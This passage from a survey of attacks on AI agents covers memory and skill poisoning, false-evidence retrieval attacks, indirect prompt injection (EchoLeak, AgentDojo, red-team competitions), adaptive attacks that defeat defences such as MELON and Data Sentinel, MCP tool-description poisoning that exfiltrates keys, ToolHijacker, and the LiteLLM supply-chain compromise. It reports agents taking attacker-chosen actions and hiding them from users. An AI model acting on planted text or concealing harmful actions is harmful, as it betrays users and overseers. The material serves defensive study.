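Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Pulipaka and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender security team as showing that planted recommendations can corrupt an assistant's memory in realistic settings.

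### An experiment with delayed attacks

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested how often planted text causes harm in a later request. Its simulated environment has 330 tools, such as email, payments and online shops. In a typical test, a tool returns the attacker's text while the agent is serving one request. The attack succeeds only if the harm occurs during a later request that is itself harmless.

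The attacker's text can survive between requests in the conversation history, in a memory store or in skills, which are reusable notes on how to do a type of task. Li and colleagues wrote 474 cases and ran each in four versions, for 1,896 tests per model. Three versions each used one of these places, and in the fourth the attack was meant to take effect immediately. The researchers used fixed rules to check the agent's tool calls and the values it supplied. Human reviewers agreed with the verdicts in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

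The table gives the attack success rate as a share of runs, averaged over seven models.

| What the attacker plants | Immediate attack | Conversation history | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction that also needs details from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Every delayed attack succeeded more often than its immediate version. GPT-5.4, for example, fell for 0.7% of the immediate attacks with false facts but 63.3% of the delayed ones that went through skills, so a test limited to single requests would have made it look almost immune. In one run with a different model, a user asked for nearby coffee shops. Because of a note it had saved earlier, the agent first asked for the ID of a private code repository and a collaborator's name. It added the collaborator to the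 repository before listing the coffee shops.

An attack that fails at first can succeed later. Li and colleagues took runs in which the agent had saved the attacker's text but caused no harm, and sent another request in a new session. For false facts in the memory of Qwen3.5-Plus, the follow-up request raised the success rate from 61% to 94% of the runs in which the agent had saved the text. Starting a new conversation clears the history but not the memory, so it doesn't protect against text the agent has already saved there.

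Some features of the experiment could have inflated the figures. A language model simulated the tools' outputs, and the researchers left out some cases that agents could not complete even when the user asked for them directly. The newest of the seven models dates from March 2026, so later models may do better or worse. But the attacks also worked in OpenCode, a framework for coding agents, where the tools actually searched the web, edited files and queried databases. The attacks' overall success rate there was about 40% for each of the two models tested, across 150 tasks per model.

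### False evidence and hidden commands

In these results, false facts succeeded more often than planted instructions, which matters for choosing a defence. Averaged over the three places where text can survive, plain instructions succeeded in 33% of runs and false facts in 56%. The comparison is rough because the cases were not identical, but some models show a large difference. When the attacker's text stayed in the conversation history, Qwen3.5-Flash followed planted instructions in 13% of runs and acted on false facts in 80%.

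Tran and colleagues also distinguish planted documents that contain misleading evidence from those that contain instructions. A hidden command, the basis of indirect prompt injection, is meant to make the model follow someone other than its user. False evidence leaves the user's request intact but corrupts the information the model uses to carry it out. In a simulated online shop, for example, a user asked a Qwen3.5-Flash agent to remove a discontinued product whose details it had saved earlier. The agent called the right tool but deleted a product the attacker had chosen, because the saved product number was false.

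A model that ignored every planted instruction could still make this mistake. It can reject a command just by recognising that the text did not come from the user, but rejecting a false product number requires evidence that the number is wrong, which the prompt may not contain. Nor can the model simply disregard what it retrieves, because the system uses retrieval to supply facts that the model lacks.

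More capable models can be more vulnerable to these attacks. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted pairs of documents that looked harmless separately. Neither document stated the false answer, but a model that combined them would infer it. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time and remained effective when clean passages outnumbered planted ones four to one. Across models from 7 billion to about a trillion parameters, the larger ones were more vulnerable, apparently because they were better at drawing the inference. Li and colleagues likewise found that all three types of delayed attack succeeded most often against the largest of four Qwen3 models.

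Filters that inspect documents one at a time do badly against such pairs. Zhang and colleagues' attack still succeeded on 72% of questions from Natural Questions against a filter that looks for passages drawing unusual attention from the model, while earlier attacks reached at most 17%. Defences such as RobustRAG try to limit the influence of any one passage by getting an answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. They work less well when the truth appears in only one document. If a supplier's email states new bank details in plain language, it contains no command for a filter to find, so the invoice assistant would need to compare the details with a record that the supplier cannot edit.

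## Instructions hidden in data

A planted document can also contain a command. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the command can be in any data that a model reads, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a code file. The attacker never needs to talk to the model, unlike in a direct injection, where the person typing the request supplies the hostile text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising this distinction. *Not what you've signed up for*, the paper by Greshake and colleagues, dealt with real applications built on language models.

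### From an email to an action

In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues tested, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The model outputs a call to the email tool, the tool returns the contents of the inbox, and ordinary code adds them to the prompt after the user's request. One message is a fake marketing email containing an instruction to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. So far the assistant has done what the user wanted by reading the inbox.

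The software now runs the model again on the longer prompt. Developers have trained the model to follow instructions in its prompt, so if the planted instruction is persuasive enough, the most likely continuation is a call to the tool that marks the deadline message as read. The software runs the call because it has the right format and the assistant has permission to manage the inbox. The model then writes a tidy summary that omits the deadline, and the user misses the deadline.

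The user's request was correct, and it stayed in the prompt the whole time. It fails to prevent the attack because it is only one of the inputs that determine what the model does. Let s be the developer's instructions, u the user's request and d the data that the tools return. The probability of a harmful action a is

P(a | s, u, d)

The attacker controls only d, and usually only part of it. But the system is safe against this attacker only if the probability stays close to zero for every d the attacker could write. A clear request may keep the probability low for nearly every d, but the attacker needs just one that works and can write it with common requests in mind.

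A model can't ignore every instruction in its data either. Users sometimes want it to follow instructions that someone else wrote, such as the steps in a program's installation manual or a manager's requests in an email. The model has to judge which instructions the user would endorse. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately made that judgement hard by choosing harmful actions that resembled the agent's current task. For example, an agent fixing a bug might receive an instruction to insert a backdoor into the same code.

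### A flaw in a deployed product

Attacks of this kind also work on commercial systems. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the retriever could pick up the email, and the instructions could make Copilot send confidential data outside the company. The employee did not have to click on anything (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Microsoft confirmed and fixed the flaw in 2025 and reported no affected customers.

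Criminals have started trying to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to do this, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, describes an attack on agents that check outside software for vulnerabilities. Attackers can take over such an agent by putting instructions in the material it inspects, so a company that adds one to protect itself may give them a new way in.

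### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, gives researchers a repeatable way to compare models and defences. It places an agent in simulated workplaces with tools such as email, a calendar, a chat service and a cloud drive. Each security test pairs a user task with an injection task. For example, the user might ask the agent to reschedule a meeting, while the data contains an instruction to delete a file as well. The benchmark checks separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Both checks are necessary because an agent that refused every task would pass the security check without doing anything useful.

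AgentDojo covers agents that call tools, but not coding agents or agents that operate a graphical interface. It comes with a fixed set of attacks, and many developers have reported only how their defences perform against those. But anyone can add stronger attacks, and the most informative AgentDojo results come from researchers who did.

### Two public competitions

Competitions bring in many attackers who adapt to what they see. In one that Andy Zou and colleagues reported in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts against tool-calling agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. The competition did not require attackers to hide what they had done.

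Dziemian and colleagues ran the second competition with the UK and US government AI institutes and several AI companies, and published the results in March 2026. The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with tool-calling agents, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a screen. The 464 participants competed for a prize pool of $40,000 and did not know which model they were attacking. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

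Some attacks succeeded against every model. The attack success rate, measured as the share of attempts that succeeded, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.0% and 1.3% for the two smaller Claude models, and 4.8% for Kimi K2, an open-weight model. The differences in percentage points are much larger by scenario. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 of the scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

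More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between attack success and scores on a difficult science test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the test, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against one as against the other. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than capability, which agrees with the results of the earlier competition.

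These rates come from conditions that favoured the attacker in some ways. Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability within a single turn. They did not test attacks over several turns. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, though people in the field often use it.

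#### Hiding the attack from the user

An attempt normally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. The evaluation used fixed rules to check the action and a language model to grade the reply. Users can often open a log of every tool call, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are too long and complicated for most people to inspect.

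Because of this requirement, the published rates understate how often agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply passed the check only about 24% of the time, so its user had a better chance of noticing that something was wrong.

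#### Attacks that work on many models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who can beat the strongest model can therefore probably use the same text to beat most of the others, but practising on a weak open model is poor preparation for attacking a strong one.

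Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with hardly any changes. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical texts that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Since the models come from different companies, Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. However, a bias in the collection makes transfer look easier than it is. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so some attacks had already been tried on several models before the rerun.

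### Published defences under adaptive attack

Researchers have proposed many defences against injection, and most looked excellent at first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the defences mainly target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model. The other ten target prompt injection, either alone or along with jailbreaks.

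The automated attacks all followed the same loop, in which a program proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the most promising to propose the next batch. In one version a language model rewrites the candidates, and in another the attacking model learns from its scores. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

| How the defence works | Defence | Attack success rate, as a share of test scenarios |
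|---|---|---|
| Marks off or repeats trusted text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Uses a separate model to filter inputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Uses a separate model to filter inputs | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs the agent a second time with a different request | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

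The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. A developer who relied on those figures would have expected few successes, but the later attacks succeeded in nearly every scenario.

MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the data and not from the user. This defence works as long as the planted text has the same effect in both runs. The automated search got past MELON with texts that caused the harmful call only in the first run, and it found many of these by chance, before Nasr and colleagues gave it any information about the defence.

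Data Sentinel, another of the 12 defences, checks for injection by having a model repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data. Failure to repeat the key is treated as a sign of injection. The attack changed the model's task but left it able to repeat the key. The model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

People were still better attackers than programs. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Testing only with automated attacks can therefore miss weaknesses that a determined person would find.

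Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, for the filters, the filter's own confidence score after every try. An ordinary criminal would often have neither. Filters may still be worth having, since they stop careless attacks with little computation. But the study shows that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is not evidence of security, and they observe that defences with such results are often among the easiest to break.

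### Better models in 2026

Newer models resist injection much better than the ones in these studies. The best evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's cards are especially useful because they distinguish the model's own resistance from the protection added by safeguards, such as filters that inspect incoming text.

In Anthropic's browser tests, an agent works through web pages that contain attacks. With reasoning on and no safeguards, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 50.7% of attempts, and VentureBeat reports 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026. Two months later, Anthropic reported 3.7% for the next Opus model, Claude Opus 5, which is about an eighth of the Opus 4.8 rate, and 0.93% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

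Safeguards lower the rates further. With them on, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The model alone still failed in a few per cent of attempts, so the zero applies only to the whole product. Claude Opus 4.8 had already reached zero on the same number of scenarios with safeguards on and reasoning off, even though the underlying model was far weaker. A low but nonzero failure rate could also produce no failures in a test of this size.

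Gray Swan, the AI security company behind the March competition, runs a more general test with strong attacks. In this test, 0.2% of single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

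A model that resists injected instructions on one test may not resist them on another. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but in the browser tests, 29.7% of attacks on it succeeded when it had no safeguards. Reasoning has no consistent effect on how easily models are attacked. It raised the success rate of browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5%, but made Claude Opus 5 slightly harder to attack.

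Other companies publish fewer comparable results. In October 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol robustness scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, as Cross reports. The second score implies that about 2.9% of the indirect attacks worked, nearly 300 times the rate for direct ones. The companies used different attacks, so this score does not show that GPT-6 Sol is weaker than Claude Opus 5. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks, and only on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. Known attacks are easier to defend against, as the 12 defences showed.

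Google's models have improved as well. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But the security firm PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in its benchmark *FrontierBreach*, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has broken. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but its tests use long business tasks that the older benchmarks lack.

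### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A real attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test, p is 0.2% and k is 15, which gives 3.0%, compared with a measured 2.0%. The gap is much wider for older models and longer series of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results for Claude Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports those for Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested on graphical interfaces without safeguards.

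| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured figures are lower because attempts are not independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and repeated attempts in a hard scenario mostly fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose one scenario in 30 is vulnerable, with a 6% chance of success per attempt, and the other 29 are safe. The average success rate for a single attempt is 6% divided by 30, or 0.2%. After 15 attempts, the attacker has a 60% chance of success in the vulnerable scenario, which gives an average of 2.0% across all 30.

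Those invented numbers reproduce both results for Claude Opus 5, though many other combinations would too. If attempts were independent, at least one of 100 would succeed 18% of the time, whereas in the example the rate would level off at about 3.3%, because only one scenario in 30 can fail. Rounding explains little of the gap, since even a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2% after 15 independent attempts.

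The attempts may also resemble one another. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Fifteen versions of the same idea give the attacker fewer than 15 separate chances, and they make a test look more thorough than it was, since a different idea might have worked. Zorz adds that training on more of these attacks left agents easier to hijack, so a larger collection is not necessarily better for training a defence.

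A low average is less reassuring for users whose own situation is the vulnerable one. In the example, an attacker who keeps trying against that one scenario will almost certainly get in. Success also depends heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 failed, even without safeguards. On graphical interfaces, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

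The formula also leaves out the reuse of successful attacks. In the March competition, an attacker needed about 200 attempts on average to beat Claude Opus 4.5. But when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had beaten, at least half worked again. An attacker could make the 200 attempts on a personal account, then send the working text to thousands of people who use the same assistant. Against those people, the attack's success rate would be closer to 50% than to 0.5%, at least until the developer notices and blocks it.

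### Can the problem be solved?

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. That same month, David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that the fix used for databases will not work for language models. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025, in a passage Willison (2025) quotes, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

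A year later, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" and said that this excited him more than any of the model's other test results (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). Schneier acknowledged the progress in the title of a post, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The Decoder suggested in a headline that prompt injection in browsers might be solved.

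Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "solved". To a security engineer, it usually means that no text an attacker could write will work. Nobody has shown this for a language model. Good reasons to doubt that training alone can achieve it include Pant and colleagues' argument about overlapping representations and the record of the 12 defences, most of which had seemed close to perfect.

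Anthropic more modestly hopes for agents that can do valuable work without significant risk from prompt injection. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which it published with Claude Opus 4.5, calls injection "far from a solved problem" but reports progress. When an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, new safeguards cut its success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 7.6% to 1.4%. The theoretical arguments don't rule out much lower rates.

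Whether low attack success rates are enough depends on how hard attackers try and what they can gain. Gray Swan's competition offered $40,000 in total, and a text that made a popular assistant redirect payments could be worth far more. An attacker with that incentive could spend months on a single product, and 15 attempts per scenario are weak evidence of how such an effort would turn out. The best evidence for the optimists would be a complete product that withstood a long, well-funded attack by skilled people who fully knew its safeguards.

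The stakes also differ between assistants. A company could reasonably accept a 0.2% failure rate in an agent that sorts newsletters, where a successful attack hides a message or two. But a single successful attack on the invoice assistant could send a large payment to a thief, and the attacker could send the same email to every company that uses the product. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist these attacks is not sufficient for such cases, and recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from deciding which actions it takes.

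## Malicious tools and tampered software

Tool poisoning means misleading a model through a tool's description, behaviour or returned output. A tool's supplier can inject instructions more directly than an outsider, who has to get text into something the agent happens to read. The supplier writes the description that goes into the agent's prompt and usually runs the code that produces the tool's results.

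### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Most of the agents in the 2025 index support the Model Context Protocol. It connects programs that offer tools, called servers, with the part of an agent's software that uses them, called the client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the official specification, describes the exchange. The client requests a server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema listing the inputs the tool accepts. The client passes these to the model. When the model outputs a call, the client forwards it to the server, which runs its own code and returns a result.

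Suppose the invoice assistant uses an outside supplier's currency converter. The converter's description could contain instructions unrelated to currencies, and the model would read them even when it isn't converting anything. If several converters are available, a carefully worded name and description could lead the model to choose this one over better ones. The converter could then return a false exchange rate or text containing a command. The supplier could also change the tool after the company has approved it.

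The protocol has some protections, but they leave gaps at each of these points. A server can declare a format for its results so that the client can check them against it. A false exchange rate would still pass that check because it is a number. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but that person would have no reason to refuse a request to convert $500 into euros.

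A server's tools can change over time as a normal part of the protocol, and a server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients. The list of tools may also depend on the caller's permissions, so an employee who reviews a server from one account may see different tools than the agent does. Tool names only have to be unique within a server. If two servers both offer a tool called "search", the client has to tell them apart without relying on the names the servers give themselves.

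### Poisoned descriptions

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed in its *MCP Security Notification* that a tool's description alone could be enough to take over an agent. In the company's test, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer connected Cursor, a popular coding agent, to a server they had written. The server offered a tool for adding two numbers, with hidden instructions in its description. When they used the tool, the agent read private files, including the keys for logging in to other computers, and sent their contents to the server as an extra input. Cursor asked for confirmation first, but its dialog box did not show the full input, so the user could not see the keys in it.

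A second experiment added a trusted server with a tool for sending emails. The malicious adding tool's description now included false rules about how the email tool worked. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient. It used the trusted email tool and never called the malicious one, and the wrong address appeared only in the details of the email tool call. A company that investigated the email tool would have found nothing wrong with it.

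Invariant Labs also described how a supplier could publish a harmless tool description, wait for users to approve it and then swap in a malicious one. If this were combined with the email attack, a server could pass review and later redirect messages without its tool appearing in the log.

Invariant Labs demonstrated these attacks on one product and reported no success rate. It also develops security products for agents, so it had a commercial interest in the problem. Models have since become much better at resisting planted instructions, and the same attacks might well fail today. But an agent with several servers still usually reads all their descriptions in one prompt, which is the design that made the attacks possible.

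Beurer-Kellner and Fischer recommended that clients show users the full tool descriptions and control how data moves between servers. They also recommended pinning, in which the client records a short fingerprint (a hash) of the approved description and refuses any description that doesn't match it. Pinning would catch a supplier who rewrote the description, but not one who changed only the code on the server.

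### Getting a tool selected

An agent with thousands of available tools can't fit every description in its prompt, so many systems use a retriever to find the few tools whose descriptions are closest to the request, and the model picks one of them. In these systems, a malicious tool is used only if the retriever returns it and the model then picks it.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, built an attack called ToolHijacker around these steps. The attacker publishes one tool on an open marketplace and knows what kind of task to target, but can't see the user's wording, the competing tools, the retriever or the model. They therefore prepare the tool's description using their own copy of the whole process. Like the planted documents in PoisonedRAG, the description has two parts, one to get the tool retrieved and the other to get it selected.

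The tests used two collections of legitimate tools, one with 199 tools and the other with 9,650. Each collection had seven target tasks, with 100 differently worded requests per task. Across eight models and two versions of the attack, the models chose the malicious tool for 70% to 100% of requests. The version that needs no access to a model's internals succeeded against GPT-4o for 96% of requests in the small collection and 85% in the large one. Without an attack, GPT-4o chose a suitable tool at least 98% of the time.

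The tool needed both parts of its description to be chosen reliably. In a test on one task, the model chose the tool with the full description for 99% of requests. With only the retrieval part, the tool always reached the model but was chosen for 5% of requests. With only the selection part, it reached the model for 65% of requests and was chosen for 63%, so the model chose it nearly every time it was an option. A plain order to choose the tool worked much less often, succeeding 4% of the time in the small collection and 27% in the large one.

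Defences against prompt injection did little to stop ToolHijacker. Two models that developers had trained to ignore instructions in data still chose the malicious tool for 87% to almost 100% of requests. A detector that checks whether a text distracts a model from a known task missed every malicious description. In the small collection, another detector, which looks for passages of improbable wording, missed six of the seven descriptions that the same version of the attack had produced. Shi and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of any out-of-place command in the descriptions, which present a tool that seems to suit the task very well.

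The eight models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. Greater resistance to injected commands may not help much, however, because a model has to rely on descriptions to choose a tool. *ToolTweak* (2025), another study of tool selection, notes that models most commonly choose tools based on their names, descriptions and input lists. The attack matters most for agents that search open marketplaces. It matters less when a company connects its assistant to ten tools it picked by hand, because the company has already made most of the selection.

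### Tools that turn harmful in the final call

A tool can also have an honest description, work properly for a while and cause harm only under particular conditions. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) call this cognitive poisoning in *Trust No Tool*. An agent may try out an unfamiliar tool first, and a run of good results gives it a reason to rely on the tool for something important, which is when the tool causes harm.

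Suppose a payment tool works correctly unless the amount is above $50,000 and the optional second approval is switched off, in which case it sends the money to the attacker. An employee who tests it with $1 payments will see every one arrive, and the assistant might use it successfully for months.

In Yan and colleagues' benchmark, each malicious tool has a hidden rule of this kind about the final call. The tool becomes harmful only if the call includes every setting on one list and at least one from a second list, and omits certain safety settings. For example, one web search tool becomes harmful only when the call exports results with cross-checking off, uses one of two ordinary search options and does not request citations. A matched safe case has the same task and outward interface, but its final call keeps the safety settings on.

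The team started from 1,753 tasks in five existing test collections and made four variants of each, some malicious and some harmless, for a total of 7,012. Two people reviewed an initial 1,753 pairs and agreed on whether to keep a pair 94.7% of the time. The team repaired or regenerated the pairs that failed the review and excluded those with unresolved disagreements. The results come from the 1,970 test cases that remained.

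Each case contains three trial calls and one proposed final call. A defence must allow or reject the final call. The trial calls get a baseline response, check whether the tool returns consistent data, and run the tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. The table shows some of the results. The attack success rate is the share of malicious cases in which the defence allows the final call.

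| Defence | Malicious calls allowed | Legitimate calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ToolShield, GuardAgent and a language-model judge, none trained on this task | 100% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 93.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge, with the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Word-frequency classifier trained on the benchmark | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| VISTA-Guard with Qwen3 8B | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral 7B | 4.2% | 5.0% |

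The three defences in the first row allowed every call. They target other threats, such as openly dangerous commands, but these final calls look like ordinary business requests. GPT-5.4 caught most of the malicious calls but also rejected four out of five legitimate ones, which would make an agent almost useless.

Yan and colleagues' own defence, VISTA-Guard, converts the trial calls into a short record of warnings, mismatched identifiers and failed consistency checks, and adds a summary of the final call's settings. A language model trained on such records then scores the risk. With Llama 3.1 8B as the scoring model, VISTA-Guard rejected 19% of legitimate calls when it had the full record and 89% when it had only the final call. It allowed about 4.5% of malicious calls in both cases.

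Yan and colleagues combine the two error rates into one score, where A is the percentage of malicious calls allowed and R is the percentage of legitimate calls rejected:

score = max(0, 100 − 2A − 1.5R)

The best version of VISTA-Guard scored 84.2, while a defence that allows everything or rejects everything scores zero. The score's weights reflect a judgement about how serious each kind of error is. When Yan and colleagues varied the weight on malicious calls, the Mistral version always came first, but some lower-ranked versions changed places at the highest weight.

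The score also weights the two rates as if malicious and legitimate calls were about equally common. If one call in 1,000 were malicious, then out of 100,000 calls the best version would block about 96 malicious ones and reject about 5,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 52 false alarms for every attack it stopped. Someone would have to review those calls, and would probably soon start approving them out of habit. On 9,216 cases from two other collections, with unfamiliar tools and simpler attacks, VISTA-Guard allowed 2.4% of the malicious calls but rejected 25.5% of the legitimate ones.

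VISTA-Guard's results may also depend on how the benchmark's attackers behave. Some of the benchmark's malicious tools show suspiciously few faults, while legitimate ones have occasional faults such as a dropped connection. The formula that summarises a tool's history therefore counts warnings as evidence of safety. An attacker who knew this could make a malicious tool produce occasional harmless warnings. Yan and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to later work, so the low rates for VISTA-Guard are weaker evidence than the failures of the older defences.

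#### Why inspecting the description does not help

The malicious and harmless versions of a tool have the same name, description and list of inputs. They differ only in code that runs on the supplier's server, which the client never receives under the protocol. Even a careful reviewer therefore can't detect the malicious version by reading the description. Pinning the description doesn't help either, because it never changes.

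Trial calls can expose a malicious tool only if it behaves differently before the harmful call or the tester happens to meet the hidden condition. In a separate test with 170 cases, GPT-5.4 judged tools on their history alone. After one or two trial calls, it allowed every final call, malicious or legitimate. After three, it blocked 56% of the malicious calls and 29% of the legitimate ones.

### The LiteLLM compromise

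An agent also depends on software that isn't in its list of tools. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program send requests to models from many companies. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week, often without choosing to, because agent frameworks and MCP servers install it as a dependency. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys.

The attack began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes new versions, ran Trivy without fixing which version it would use, and it ran a tampered copy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, explains how this exposed the credentials for publishing the library. All the build steps shared one environment, where those credentials were stored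 as long-lived secrets, so the scanner could read them even though it didn't need them.

The attackers then uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, the main public index of Python software, bypassing the company's normal release process. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The malicious code in 1.82.8 ran every time Python started on the machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware collected cloud and login keys, database passwords, and any secrets stored in the program's environment. The malware sent them to a web address that resembled one of the company's own.

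FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents, discovered the attack by luck. A Model Context Protocol plugin running inside Cursor had installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. A bug in the malware made it keep launching copies of itself until the computer crashed, which prompted an engineer to investigate. Without the bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

#### How many systems were exposed

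Published accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM reported about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the first user report at 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and the quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI runs the index and carried out the quarantine, so its timeline is the better evidence. Anyone who checked installation records for only the first 40 minutes after the upload could have missed most of the exposure.

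People and automated systems downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM usually gets about 1,700 installs a minute, which would be roughly 258,000 over that period, so about 46% of installs fetched a bad version. These installs took whatever version was newest. Fewer organisations were affected than there were downloads, because one company's automated builds can install the same package many times a day.

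Users were safe if they had pinned an earlier version, ran LiteLLM's official container image (the software packaged with everything it needs), or used its cloud service. The quality of a company's model and the care it took over its prompts did not affect whether it was safe.

The attack was part of a longer campaign, which Datadog Security Labs traces through Trivy, npm (the JavaScript package index) and the security company Checkmarx before it reached LiteLLM. Three days later, the campaign reached telnyx, a Python library for telephone services. According to PyPI, such campaigns keep going because malware steals publishing credentials from developers' machines, and attackers use those credentials to compromise more packages.

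#### The repair

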